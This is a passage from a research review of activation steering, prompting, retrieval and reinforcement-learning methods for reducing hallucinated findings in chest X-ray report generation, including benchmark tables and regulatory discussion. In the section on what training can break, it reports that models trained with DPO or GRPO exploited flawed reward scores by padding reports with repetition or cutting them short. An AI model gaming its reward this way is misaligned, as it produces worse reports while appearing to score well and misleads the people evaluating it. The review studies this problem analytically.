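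Instead of looking for cleaner features, researchers can limit where an edit applies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, measured how much each word in a description depends on the picture:

Δ = log p(word, with the image) − log p(word, without the image)

The preceding words were the same in both cases. For most words Δ was close to zero, so a constant push mainly affects words that hardly depend on the image.

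Their method finds a direction that separates image-dependent words from the rest, then refines it with answers that people have corrected. While the model writes, it also runs without the image, and the steering gets stronger when the two sets of word probabilities differ more. This doubles the computing time. The researchers tested each step on AMBER, a set of everyday pictures with lists of the objects they contain:

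| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Answers with a hallucination | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| Initial direction, fixed strength | 35.9% | 45.4% |
| Refined direction, fixed strength | 28.1% | 44.5% |
| Refined direction, adaptive strength | 19.7% | 51.8% |

At a fixed strength, steering reduced hallucinations partly by leaving objects out. Adapting the strength prevented these omissions. In a newer Qwen model, hallucinations similarly fell from 29.0% to 16.7%, while coverage barely changed. This is the best evidence that steering at the wrong words causes some of the damage.

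Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, instead vary the steering direction with the question. They sorted questions about pictures into four groups by meaning and computed a "truthfulness" direction for each group from correct and incorrect answers. For a new question, the method uses the direction from the most similar group. It also adds a second direction, computed from clear and noisy images, and edits only the attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) where the differences were largest.

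In LLaVA's picture descriptions, the share of sentences with an invented object fell from 51.0% to 30.8%. On yes-or-no questions, steering with a single fixed direction helped less than steering with varying directions, and Qwen-VL did worse with the fixed direction than with no steering when the questions were about position. Accuracy still collapsed when the steering was too strong or changed too many heads.

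Both methods would need changes for X-ray reports. Yin and colleagues choose the direction from the text of the question, but a report-writing model gets nearly the same instruction for every patient, so the direction would nearly always be the same. Choosing it based on the image or the sentence in progress would make more sense. Zhang and colleagues' method would steer most strongly at words that depend on the image, so it would probably do little about "unchanged", which models often write regardless of the image.

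Some of the clinical experiments described so far, such as RadVLM's, make selective edits, but none compares steering at chosen words with steering at every word. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' text models, directions for the wrong disease chapter did harm, which supports choosing the direction case by case. However, they used diagnosis codes to choose it, and a report-writing model would not have those codes.

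## Does steering work better than a prompt?

In general language models, a written instruction usually controls the output better than steering does. No published study seems to compare the two on the same report-writing model and the same X-rays. Other changes to the prompt have had mixed results in clinical tests, and one change more than doubled the share of reports with a false finding.

### Prompts against steering in general models

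The main evidence comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark run on the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The researchers steered at two layers in each model and took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of existing SAE features. For each concept, they tried to make the model include the concept in its answers to ten everyday requests. To test prompting, they had another language model write an instruction to include the concept and put it before the request. They tried each steering method at 14 strengths, picked the best strength using half of the requests, and scored it on the other half.

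A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with a zero anywhere scores 0.

| Method | Average score | Wins against SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
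| LoReFT (a trained edit to the hidden states) | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (a single trained direction) | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Contrast direction | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | – |

Answers steered with SAE features averaged 0.165. Since no answer can score between 0 and 1, at least 83% of them got a zero on at least one criterion. The average for prompting rose from about 0.71 in the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the SAE average stayed near 0.17.

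The table is stronger evidence against the usual ways of finding a steering direction than against steering in general. Wu and colleagues list LoReFT with the fine-tuning methods, but like steering, it edits hidden states and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Unlike the usual methods, LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn their edits from examples of the desired answers. All the clinical experiments with report-writing models used SAE features or contrast directions, the two weakest methods in the table.

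Bad labels may explain part of the SAEs' poor result. Wu and colleagues took the labels from a public collection that leans towards individual words and often misses broader ideas. To correct for this, they picked, for each concept, the feature that best detected it in labelled examples. Detection improved from an AUROC of 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

### Better labels narrow the gap

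A reply from May 2026, *Steering LLMs?*, describes a more successful way to label features. The researchers used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of words in a post that activated it, then found the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches.

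On the larger Gemma, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA averaged 0.60 and 0.58 for that model. They scored far above the original SAE result and also beat contrast directions. But the researchers write that steering is "still not fully competitive with prompting", although they claim in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The simpler labels raised the prompting scores as well.

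The match with LoRA also comes from an unequal comparison. Wu and colleagues had to steer towards every concept on a list they started with, while the reply keeps only the topics for which a good feature turned up, and LoRA was never tested on those topics. The reply also suggests that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, which would have put SAEs at a disadvantage, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept. The new method did not steer a Llama model well.

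Steering with the new features came close to prompting at including the concept, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the request. Two published answers show this. When an "alcohol" feature was raised, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French but then advised the user to drink responsibly, and the answer scored 1.5. When a "China" feature was raised, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which got full marks for the concept but 0 overall. The researchers call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

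Neither study tests whether a model mentions a finding, such as an effusion, only when the patient has it, which is what a hospital needs. A high score requires the concept in every answer, so the prompt "Always mention a pleural effusion" would score very well. The result does suggest that a capable model will follow a rule about what to write, and a rule can include a condition, such as "describe changes only if you have an earlier image". A fixed steering vector has no such condition unless someone adds a mechanism that decides when to apply it.

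### Narrower questions

Wang and Li tested a simple change of wording on chest X-rays by asking whether one particular finding was present instead of asking for all the findings. In the five models that generate text, the share of answers with a hallucination fell by 18 to 75 percentage points, with an average of 55. They recommend yes-or-no questions as the most cost-effective first defence wherever they fit the workflow.

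Most of that drop could come from asking about fewer findings. An answer to the open question can be wrong about any of 12 findings. If a model had an independent 15% chance of error on each one, 86% of its full answers would contain at least one error, compared with 15% of its answers about a single finding, even though its accuracy per finding would be the same.

The mix of questions also made some models look better than they were. The correct answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so a model that always answered yes would be wrong in 21% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had the lowest error rates, 20.8% and 20.9%, but their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 52.7% and 50.0%, and random guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate (29.8%) but a much better balanced accuracy (74.2%). A fair test would ask all 12 questions about every image,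 assemble the answers into a report and count both false and missing findings. Wang and Li did not run such a test, and they left the effect of rewording their prompts to future work.

They also let the six models vote on each finding, which requires neither a new prompt nor access to hidden states. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last two are calculated from those columns, using the average of 1.6 findings present and 10.4 absent per image.

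| A finding counts if | Absent findings reported | Present findings missed | False per image | Missed per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| At least two do | 14.9% | 30.0% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| At least three do | 5.4% | 53.0% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| At least four do | 0.8% | 72.7% | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| The vote passes, with better-calibrated models counting for more | 9.9% | 35.8% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
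| The vote passes, with weights set for each model and finding | 5.0% | 51.9% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The last rule gives the headline result, an 84.8% cut in false findings compared with a rule that accepts anything any of the six models reports. Nobody would use that baseline rule in practice, and the share of missed findings quadrupled.

Requiring more votes mainly reduces false findings while missing more real ones. Weighting the models by calibration (how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy) did somewhat better, missing 35.8% of real findings at a false-positive rate of 9.9%. Choosing at random between the two-vote and three-vote rules, in the proportion that gives the same false-positive rate, would miss about 42%. The weighted vote still made about 1.6 errors per image, the same number as a program that never reports any of the 12 findings.

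### Adding other patients' reports

A prompt can also include example reports. In retrieval, a program searches a collection for similar X-rays and adds their reports to the prompt. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLaVA-1.5, a general model, on 100 studies from MIMIC-CXR. For each study, it retrieved three reports from a pool of 400 studies of other patients. A third condition deliberately used reports with the wrong diseases.

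| Reports in the prompt | Hallucination rate | Omission rate | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 80% | 0.201 |
| From similar X-rays | 80% | 74% | 0.402 |
| With the wrong diseases | 98% | 78% | 0.043 |

Using reports from similar X-rays doubled F1 and reduced omissions by six points, but it also increased hallucinations by 48 points. F1 alone is therefore not enough to judge the method.

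The model mostly copied from the examples. Idoko and colleagues found that 95% of the reports it wrote with similar examples contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. The longest run was 70 words. Some of the copied text gave details of another patient, such as a missing right breast or the position of a catheter.

To check whether the overlap was a coincidence, the researchers compared the reports written without examples with the examples the model would have received. A false finding appeared in those unseen examples in 18% of cases, compared with 76% when the model saw the examples.

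Idoko and colleagues blame the search program rather than the model. The program returned at least one abnormal report for 24 of the 28 patients without disease labels, and they conclude that it matches anatomy and imaging technique instead of disease. That count is weaker evidence than it looks. If 28% of the pool was normal, like the test set, three reports picked at random would include an abnormal one for about 27 of the 28 patients, so the search did slightly better than chance. The model is also partly at fault, since it copied findings without checking them against the image.

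Choosing the examples more carefully might help. When the researchers kept only reports whose diseases sufficiently matched the patient's, unsupported findings in the examples fell from 2.18 to 0.84 per patient, and the examples still covered 60% of the patient's real findings. But this filter used the radiologist's labels, which a hospital would not have before the report is written. When the filter used labels from the model's first draft instead, coverage fell to 16%. The researchers did not generate new reports with either filter. A specialised model might also copy less than LLaVA-1.5, which missed most findings in every condition.

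### Models trained on one prompt

An instruction only works if the model follows it, and some report-writing models may not. MAIRA-2 was trained on about 511,000 examples built from a few fixed templates. The template for ordinary reports, which Bouzid and colleagues reproduce, starts by describing the model as an expert radiology assistant. The images come next, then an instruction to describe the findings, then the indication, technique and comparison, with "N/A" for any missing section. Training taught the model to reproduce what the radiologist wrote, never to follow a new instruction.

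A sentence such as "Do not mention earlier exams" would therefore be unlike anything in that training, and MAIRA-2 might ignore it or write a worse report. It might also follow the instruction, because its decoder started out as Vicuna, a chat model, and could have kept some of Vicuna's ability to follow instructions.

When Jeong and colleagues compared report generators, they ran MAIRA-2 on its published template but wrote their own instruction for MedGemma-4B, a more general medical model, telling it to produce only the findings section and not to repeat the other sections. RadVLM, a conversational model, should also be easier to instruct than MAIRA-2. Steering may therefore be most likely to outperform prompting in models like MAIRA-2, where new instructions are unreliable but anyone with the weights can edit the hidden states.

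### What another image can add

Neither rewording the prompt nor steering can give a model information it doesn't have. Small effusions collect at the back of the chest, where the diaphragm can hide them on a frontal X-ray. Telling a model to look carefully for effusions won't make that fluid visible, and strengthening an effusion feature will only make the model more likely to report an effusion without evidence. A lateral X-ray may show the fluid.

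When Bannur and colleagues withheld the lateral image and the technique section from MAIRA-2 for patients who had a lateral image, the F1 for pleural effusion fell from 71.4 to 64.7. Some of the loss could come from the missing text, and the researchers suspect that the model relies on the written sections as a shortcut instead of making full use of the images.

Training a model with real inputs also makes it less likely to refer to inputs it wasn't given. A version of MAIRA-2 trained without lateral images or technique sections referred to a lateral view in about 36% of its reports, the usual rate in the dataset, though it had never been given one. The version trained with both did so in only 5.1% of reports when those inputs were absent.

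Giving the model an earlier scan similarly lets it determine whether the effusion is new, whereas a prompt or steering vector alone can at best stop it from writing "unchanged". Bannur and colleagues found that withholding the earlier scan mainly reduced clinical accuracy, while withholding the comparison section mainly made the wording less like the radiologist's.

### The comparison nobody has run

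The radiology steering studies did not include a prompting baseline. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues deliberately left the prompt unchanged and left comparisons with other methods that act during writing to future work. Bouzid and colleagues cite AxBench's result in favour of prompting but did not test an instruction on MAIRA-2. Li and colleagues compared their direction with other directions, but not with a written instruction. Outside radiology, the discharge-note study tested both role prompts and steering but measured them on different scales.

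Invented comparisons would be a good first target, because the correct behaviour is clear: a model with no earlier scan or report shouldn't describe a change. MAIRA-2 still makes this error in more than a third of reports when it has no earlier material, and its public SAEs include a feature for describing findings without comparison. Each patient's X-ray would go through the model six times:

| Version | What it would show |
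|---|---|
| Standard prompt | The starting error rate |
| Standard prompt with "There is no earlier exam. Describe only this image." | The effect of the instruction |
| Standard prompt with the comparison feature steered | The effect of steering |
| Instruction and steering together | Whether the two effects add up |
| Standard prompt with an irrelevant sentence of the same length | The effect of departing from the template |
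| Standard prompt with another feature steered at the same strength | The effect of disturbing the hidden states |

Repeating the test on MedGemma, with a contrast direction in place of the SAE feature, would show if the model's ability to follow instructions affects whether steering or prompting works better.

A fair comparison would put equal effort into tuning the prompt and the steering. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried eight steering strengths and three numbers of features on 200 validation studies, which makes 24 settings. The prompt should therefore be the best of at least 24 wordings, chosen on the same studies. The final test should also include several paraphrases of that prompt, in case its success depends on its exact wording.

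Comparing steering with a prompt on false and missing findings takes more than one instruction. "Report only what you are sure of" and "Mention every possible abnormality" would probably move the threshold for reporting a finding in opposite directions, much as changing the steering strength does. Researchers could write a series of instructions between these extremes, plot the missing and false findings for each, and compare the resulting curve with steering's. A better curve for steering would justify the extra work of training SAEs and screening features. If the curves coincided, a hospital could get the same result by changing the prompt.

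## Does steering work better than further training?

Further training seems to improve reports considerably more than steering does. Reinforcement learning raised RadVLM's GREEN score by 3.6 points, while steering raised it by about one point. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call their gains moderate compared with those from training and don't offer steering as a replacement. Steering takes far fewer resources to set up and is easier to switch off, but both advantages are smaller in practice than they first appear.

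### Three ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the radiologist's report one token at a time. The model receives the image and the report so far, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −sum of log p(next token, given the image and the earlier tokens)

If the radiologist wrote "left effusion" and the model gave "left" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so confusing left with right raises the loss no more than confusing two synonyms.

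Preference training uses two reports on the same X-ray and teaches the model to favour the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, increases the margin

margin = log [p_new(better) / p_old(better)] − log [p_new(worse) / p_old(worse)]

where p_old comes from the model before training. If training makes the better report twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the margin is log 4, or 1.39.

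Radiologists don't have time to rank tens of thousands of pairs of reports, so *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used an automatic score called GREEN. The model wrote four reports for each X-ray, GREEN scored each one against the radiologist's report, and the reports with the highest and lowest scores became the pair.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes reports and receives a reward for each. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several reports per X-ray, often eight, and judges each against the rest of its group:

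advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four reports have RadCliQ scores of 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score. The advantages are then −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two reports more likely and the first two less likely. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes gradual. DPO, as Hein and colleagues used it, learns from a fixed set of reports, whereas GRPO keeps sampling new ones as the model changes.

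### What training has achieved

Hein and colleagues applied DPO to two chest X-ray models. On MIMIC-CXR, the GREEN score rose from 24.9 to 32.5 (out of 100) for CheXagent and from 32.6 to 38.7 for CheXagent-2. They had also used GREEN to choose the training pairs, so a separate measure is more convincing. The average of four CheXbert F1 scores rose from 47.9 to 51.4 for CheXagent, but only from 55.1 to 56.4 for CheXagent-2.

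Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an updated RadVLM with GRPO. They first fine-tuned a general 8-billion-parameter model on more than a million image-text pairs, then ran reinforcement learning on about 154,000 prompts, with eight reports per prompt and RadCliQ as the reward. The table shows their result beside the steering result for RadVLM.

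| Measure | Unsteered → steered | Before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 27.7 → 28.8 | 29.1 → 32.7 |
| RadGraph F1 | 18.6 → 21.0 | 19.0 → 25.8 |
| CheXbert F1 | 47.7 → 50.3 | 49.0 → 57.0 |
| RadCliQ (lower is better) | 1.193 → 1.159 | 1.14 → 0.86 |

Steering and GRPO were tested on RadVLM in separate experiments, and nobody seems to have published a direct comparison, although five researchers worked on both studies. Both teams apparently used the same test set, because they describe the same selection from MIMIC-CXR and got nearly identical GREEN scores for the unmodified LLaVA-Rad (28.5 and 28.6). Their starting scores for RadVLM differ, perhaps because they used different versions or generation settings. As a result, steered RadVLM scored slightly lower on GREEN than RadVLM did in the other study before any reinforcement learning.

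GREEN is the fairest measure in the table. The GRPO reward was RadCliQ, which is partly computed from RadGraph and CheXbert scores. GREEN was not used in GRPO training but was used to choose the features for steering, so it should favour steering if anything. GRPO still improved GREEN more than three times as much as steering did. The average report also shrank from 207 to 171 characters under GRPO, so the gain didn't come from padding.

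Gundersen and colleagues don't give separate counts of false and missing findings. The shorter reports make it less likely that GRPO increased false findings by a fifth, as steering did, but we would need the counts to be sure. The improvement was also smaller for rare diseases. When every disease label counts equally, CheXbert F1 rose from 30.5 to 33.4, still below LLaVA-Rad's 39.2.

Error counts do exist for CheXOne, a smaller model trained with GRPO. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, used GREEN to compare it with MedGemma on 100 reports:

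| Errors per report | CheXOne | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 1.54 | 1.04 |
| Missing finding | 2.22 | 2.76 |
| Wrong location | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Wrong severity | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Invented comparison | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The totals are almost equal, at 4.11 and 4.21. CheXOne missed fewer findings but invented more, the same trade-off that steering produced in RadVLM. But the two models differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues report that effect only for multiple-choice questions, where accuracy rose from 89.2% to 96.2%.

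In a blinded comparison, senior radiologists preferred CheXOne's draft to a resident's in 30% of cases, preferred the resident's in 45% and rated the two equal in the rest. Nobody has run a similar comparison for a steered report-writing model.

Training can also teach a model to do something new, whereas steering can only strengthen or weaken what the existing weights compute. When Gundersen and colleagues also applied GRPO directly to the general model, without the X-ray fine-tuning, its score for drawing boxes around parts of the anatomy rose from 11.1 to 79.0 out of 100. *CARE-X* (2026) describes a model trained first with extra output layers for tasks such as detection, and then with reinforcement learning. The model can write out the position of a finding about as accurately as a dedicated detection layer.

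### Training models not to cite unseen scans

Invented comparisons with earlier exams are the closest thing to a like-for-like case, because researchers have tried both steering and further training on them. In 2022, Ramesh and colleagues stripped the MIMIC-CXR training data of references to earlier exams, released the result as CXR-PRO and retrained a system that builds reports by retrieving text from existing ones. This left the system fewer comparisons to retrieve.

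In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues used DPO to teach a model to prefer reports that don't refer to nonexistent exams. This reduced the number of lines mentioning such exams by 69% to 79%, while clinical accuracy stayed about the same. In their main test, Li and colleagues used steering to remove about a quarter of the sentences with comparison words. The models and counting methods differ, but the gap is large enough to favour DPO.

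RadVLM, a more recent example, was trained on reports without references to earlier studies. GREEN still counted about six significant invented comparisons per 100 test reports, and steering aimed at other errors removed 30% of these comparisons. Cleaning the training data therefore left some for steering to remove, but without a version of RadVLM trained on the original reports, it's unclear how many the cleaning prevented.

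Training a model to write better reports overall doesn't necessarily remove the habit. In one example from Hein and colleagues, the unmodified CheXagent-2 called the outline of the heart "stable". After DPO with GREEN, the model correctly reported two small effusions it had missed, but described both the heart and the central chest as stable. The radiologist's report made no comparison. The senior radiologists who reviewed CheXOne's drafts also complained about comparisons with earlier studies, even though GREEN found almost none in the 100 reports above.

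Li and colleagues object that a model retrained on reports with the comparisons removed permanently loses the ability to describe change, even when a hospital supplies the earlier scan. This is a fair objection to removing every comparison, but it doesn't apply to training on a mixture of patients with and without earlier scans. In the tests of MedGemma and MAIRA-2 described earlier, models trained with real earlier studies invented fewer comparisons when given no earlier study. Developers could also restrict the preference pairs to patients without an earlier scan, so that the model learns when a comparison is appropriate. A fixed steering vector needs a separate switch to turn it off when an earlier scan is available.

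### What the lower cost leaves out

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues estimate that steering RadVLM took about 27 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Collecting the hidden states took six hours, training the SAEs less than one, and the causal screen about 20. Their estimate for GRPO on RadVLM is about 350 GPU-hours. Unlike GRPO, steering also adds to the time it takes to write each report, by less than 5%. At 5%, the extra time would cancel the saving only after about 6,500 GPU-hours of report writing.

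The 350 GPU-hours would take about 11 hours on the 32-GPU setup that Gundersen and colleagues list, although Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe GRPO as taking several days per model. Other projects used more GPU time. CheXOne, for example, took about 800 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and then about 1,300 for reinforcement learning on 17 tasks.

The table of compute used for steering omits the search for the best settings, but this would probably add little. The screen had to produce 200,000 reports and took 20 GPU-hours, so it processed about 10,000 reports per GPU-hour. Testing every combination of the listed strengths, list lengths, editing rules and boost sizes on 200 studies would require about 58,000 reports, or about six more GPU-hours. This assumes that the 20 GPU-hours include scoring with GREEN, itself a 7-billion-parameter model. The GRPO figure also seems to cover only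 one run. Gundersen and colleagues compared four rewards, and four runs at 350 GPU-hours each would take 1,400 GPU-hours.

Every new model, and every update that changes the weights, needs its own SAEs and its own screen. At RadVLM's rate, three models would take about 80 GPU-hours, far less than one GRPO run.

Both methods would need clinical checking, which is likely to cost more than the computing for either. The Mayo Clinic evaluation of MAIRA-X used 1,683 radiologist reviews. Assuming five minutes per review, that is about 140 hours of specialist time. Changing the steering strength changes the reports even though the weights stay the same, so a hospital that does this may have to repeat some of the checking.

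Steering may reduce the need for data more than the need for computing. It required at most 3,300 studies in total, which a hospital could assemble more easily than the 154,000 prompts in the GRPO run. It is unclear whether GRPO would work with a few thousand prompts.

### Do the two gains add up?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that steering complements GRPO because CheXOne, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, had the largest relative gain of the three models. But they steered CheXOne in the mode where it writes the findings directly, whereas every prompt during reinforcement learning included an instruction to reason step by step before answering. This mismatch weakens their argument. Zhang and colleagues found that the direct mode was only slightly worse on multiple-choice questions (94.7% against 96.2%), but they don't report the difference for written reports.

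It could be much larger there. With reasoning, CheXOne had a RadCliQ score of about 0.94 on MIMIC-CXR. In the steering study, it scored 1.339 before steering and 1.237 after. The two teams used different test sets and possibly different versions of the score. But MAIRA-2 scored about 1.4 in both Zhang and colleagues' and Gundersen and colleagues' results, so the choice of test set probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Steering may have recovered part of what CheXOne lost by skipping its reasoning, in which case adding one sentence to the prompt asking it to reason could have helped more.

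The comparison also lacks a version of CheXOne without reinforcement learning. LLaVA-Rad, which was trained without it, gained 2.9 GREEN points from steering, close to CheXOne's 2.6. The similar gains fit the idea that reinforcement learning leaves room for improvement through steering, but the two models differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Zhang and colleagues have released the weights from both stages of training, so researchers could steer CheXOne before and after GRPO, with reasoning switched on. They could do the same with RadVLM. If steering helped as much after GRPO as before, and error counts showed the same pattern, the gains from GRPO and steering would be additive.

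### What training can break

Training can exploit a flawed score more aggressively than steering has so far. When Hein and colleagues chose the DPO settings with the highest GREEN score, CheXagent's reports grew from 56 to 140 words on average, mostly through repetition. The radiologists' reports averaged 58. Hein and colleagues therefore introduced a version of GREEN with a penalty for length:

adjusted GREEN = GREEN / max(length of report / length of reference, 1)

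A report twice as long as the reference loses half its score. Choosing the settings by this measure instead produced DPO reports that averaged 69 words. KTO, another preference method, which needs only "good" and "bad" labels instead of pairs, raised GREEN to 32.8 and left the average length at 56 words, so at least some of the improvement does not come from longer reports.

The reward can also make reports too short. When Gundersen and colleagues rewarded RadGraph F1 alone, the average report length fell from 207 to 93 characters. RadGraph F1 rose slightly, from 19.0 to 20.1, while GREEN fell from 29.1 to 23.5 and CheXbert F1 fell from 49.0 to 34.1.

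Newer rewards are meant to tie the text to the image. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model draws boxes around regions of the chest and describes each region before it writes the report. It receives the reward for correct facts only if the boxes are in the right places. This should make it harder to score well with stock phrases, though a model could still box the right region and describe it wrongly.

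Training on one task can also harm others. Hein and colleagues tested their models on six other tasks, such as identifying the view and answering questions. After DPO with GREEN, CheXagent-2's average across the six stayed at 82.2%. Its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 80.5% on questions about images and from 78.7% to 77.9% on image-text reasoning, but the other four tasks improved. Gundersen and colleagues ran GRPO separately for report writing and for locating findings, and they don't say how well the model trained on report writing still locates findings. Steering could disturb other tasks too, but a developer can turn it off for those tasks.

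A hospital can reverse further training by keeping the old weights and loading them again, or it can run both versions and send each patient's images to the appropriate one. If the developers train with LoRA, they can remove the added matrices. Steering is still more convenient because the hospital can strengthen, weaken or cancel the edit for each patient by changing one number. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest lowering this number where false findings are the main concern, but they have published RadVLM's test-set error counts for only one strength. It therefore isn't known how many false findings a weaker edit would avoid, or how many of the findings recovered by steering it would lose.

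## What evidence would a hospital need before using a steered model?

Radiologists in a few places already use AI to draft reports, but no product appears to use feature steering. Companies rarely describe how they adjust a model's internals, so a steered product could exist without the public knowing. A hospital considering one would need to know two things that no published study reports: which dangerous findings steering adds to and removes from reports, checked against the images, and how many of the resulting errors radiologists catch.

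### Where AI drafts reports today

South Korea had approved its first generative AI medical device, AIRead-CXR, by early April 2026, according to The Biotech Review's *Beyond the Headline*. The device drafts chest X-ray reports. In June the country approved a second drafting tool, Deepnoid's M4CXR, which covers 41 types of normal and abnormal findings (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*).

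The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not seem to have authorised a comparable product. A news story reprinted in June in *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) reported that the FDA had authorised none of the drafting tools from Cognita, Aidoc, Voio and Harrison.ai. Three of these companies now have the agency's breakthrough designation, which brings priority contact with the FDA but no permission to sell. Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced Cognita's designation, and *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reported Aidoc's. Harrison.ai announced its own in late November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Harrison.ai describes its drafting device as investigational and adds that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation.

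The FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth in September, but that tool detects and locates abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

Some US radiologists use AI drafts. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied 11,980 radiograph readings done with AI drafts during patient care at Northwestern in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025). HOPPR sells a program that assembles drafts from other AI models' findings, according to *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

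One European product goes further, though only for mammograms. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara's September certification lets its software report normal breast screens in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist.

### Would a new steering strength need new approval?

In the US, the maker of a device generally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid repeated submissions, the maker can get FDA authorisation for a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. The maker can then make any listed change that passes its tests without a new submission. FDA slides describe these plans as optional.

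The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of a December 2024 text. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary by two lawyers, describes the same basic arrangement. The 2024 text concentrates on retraining and does not mention steering. However, the FDA defines a significant change by its possible effect on patients, so a steering change probably isn't exempt just because it leaves the weights alone.

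Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples resemble steering. In one, the maker of a patient monitor wants fewer false alarms, and the plan allows the change only if sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. In the other, a program checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The plan lets the maker retrain it to detect misplaced tubes better, but adding pneumothorax detection requires a new submission.

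| Situation | Likely result in the US | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| The maker changes the strength within an authorised plan, and the new setting passes its tests | No new submission | The rule is settled, but the FDA would first have to accept steering as a planned change |
| The maker changes the strength without a plan, and the reported findings change | Probably a new submission | The rule is settled; applying it to steering is interpretation |
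| Each hospital gets its own strength | No new submission if the plan covers the local settings and the reasons for them | The guidance covers local changes; applying it to steering is interpretation |
| The authorised device already has a switch that turns steering off when there is an earlier scan | Using the switch is not a change to the device | Interpretation |
| The maker uses steering to add a finding outside the authorised use | A new submission | Close to the feeding-tube example |

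A plan covers changes made by the maker. A hospital that moved the steering strength outside the planned range would be using a version the FDA had not reviewed.

The EU has similar rules. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, makers of certified devices need the certifying body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The AI Act of 2024 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, but the definition excludes changes the maker planned for in the original assessment. Changing the steering strength within a range the maker had declared and tested from the start would probably not count as a substantial modification, though this too is interpretation. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to both laws, so a hospital would have to check which version applies.

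### A side-by-side test

Even if a steered model were approved, a hospital would still need evidence of how steering affects its own patients. Researchers could run the model on each X-ray with and without steering, using the same prompt and rule for choosing words. A third run with a random vector of the same length as the steering vector would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

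Several radiologists would first read each image and agree on a list of findings. They would do this without seeing any draft report, because a draft that mentions a small effusion could lead a reader to see one. Other radiologists would then compare the reports with the image and the list, without knowing which version of the model produced each report.

There is a precedent for judging reports without a written reference. Hwang and colleagues had seven thoracic radiologists assess AI reports directly, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. A panel is useful because one radiologist's error count is so unreliable (0.21 in Schwartz and colleagues' test, where 1 is perfect). If the radiologists' mistakes are independent, the reliability of an average over k of them is

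0.21k / (1 + 0.21(k − 1))

This gives 0.44 for three radiologists and 0.65 for seven. Radiologists should agree more easily on whether one named finding is present than on the total number of errors, so three may be enough to judge a single finding.

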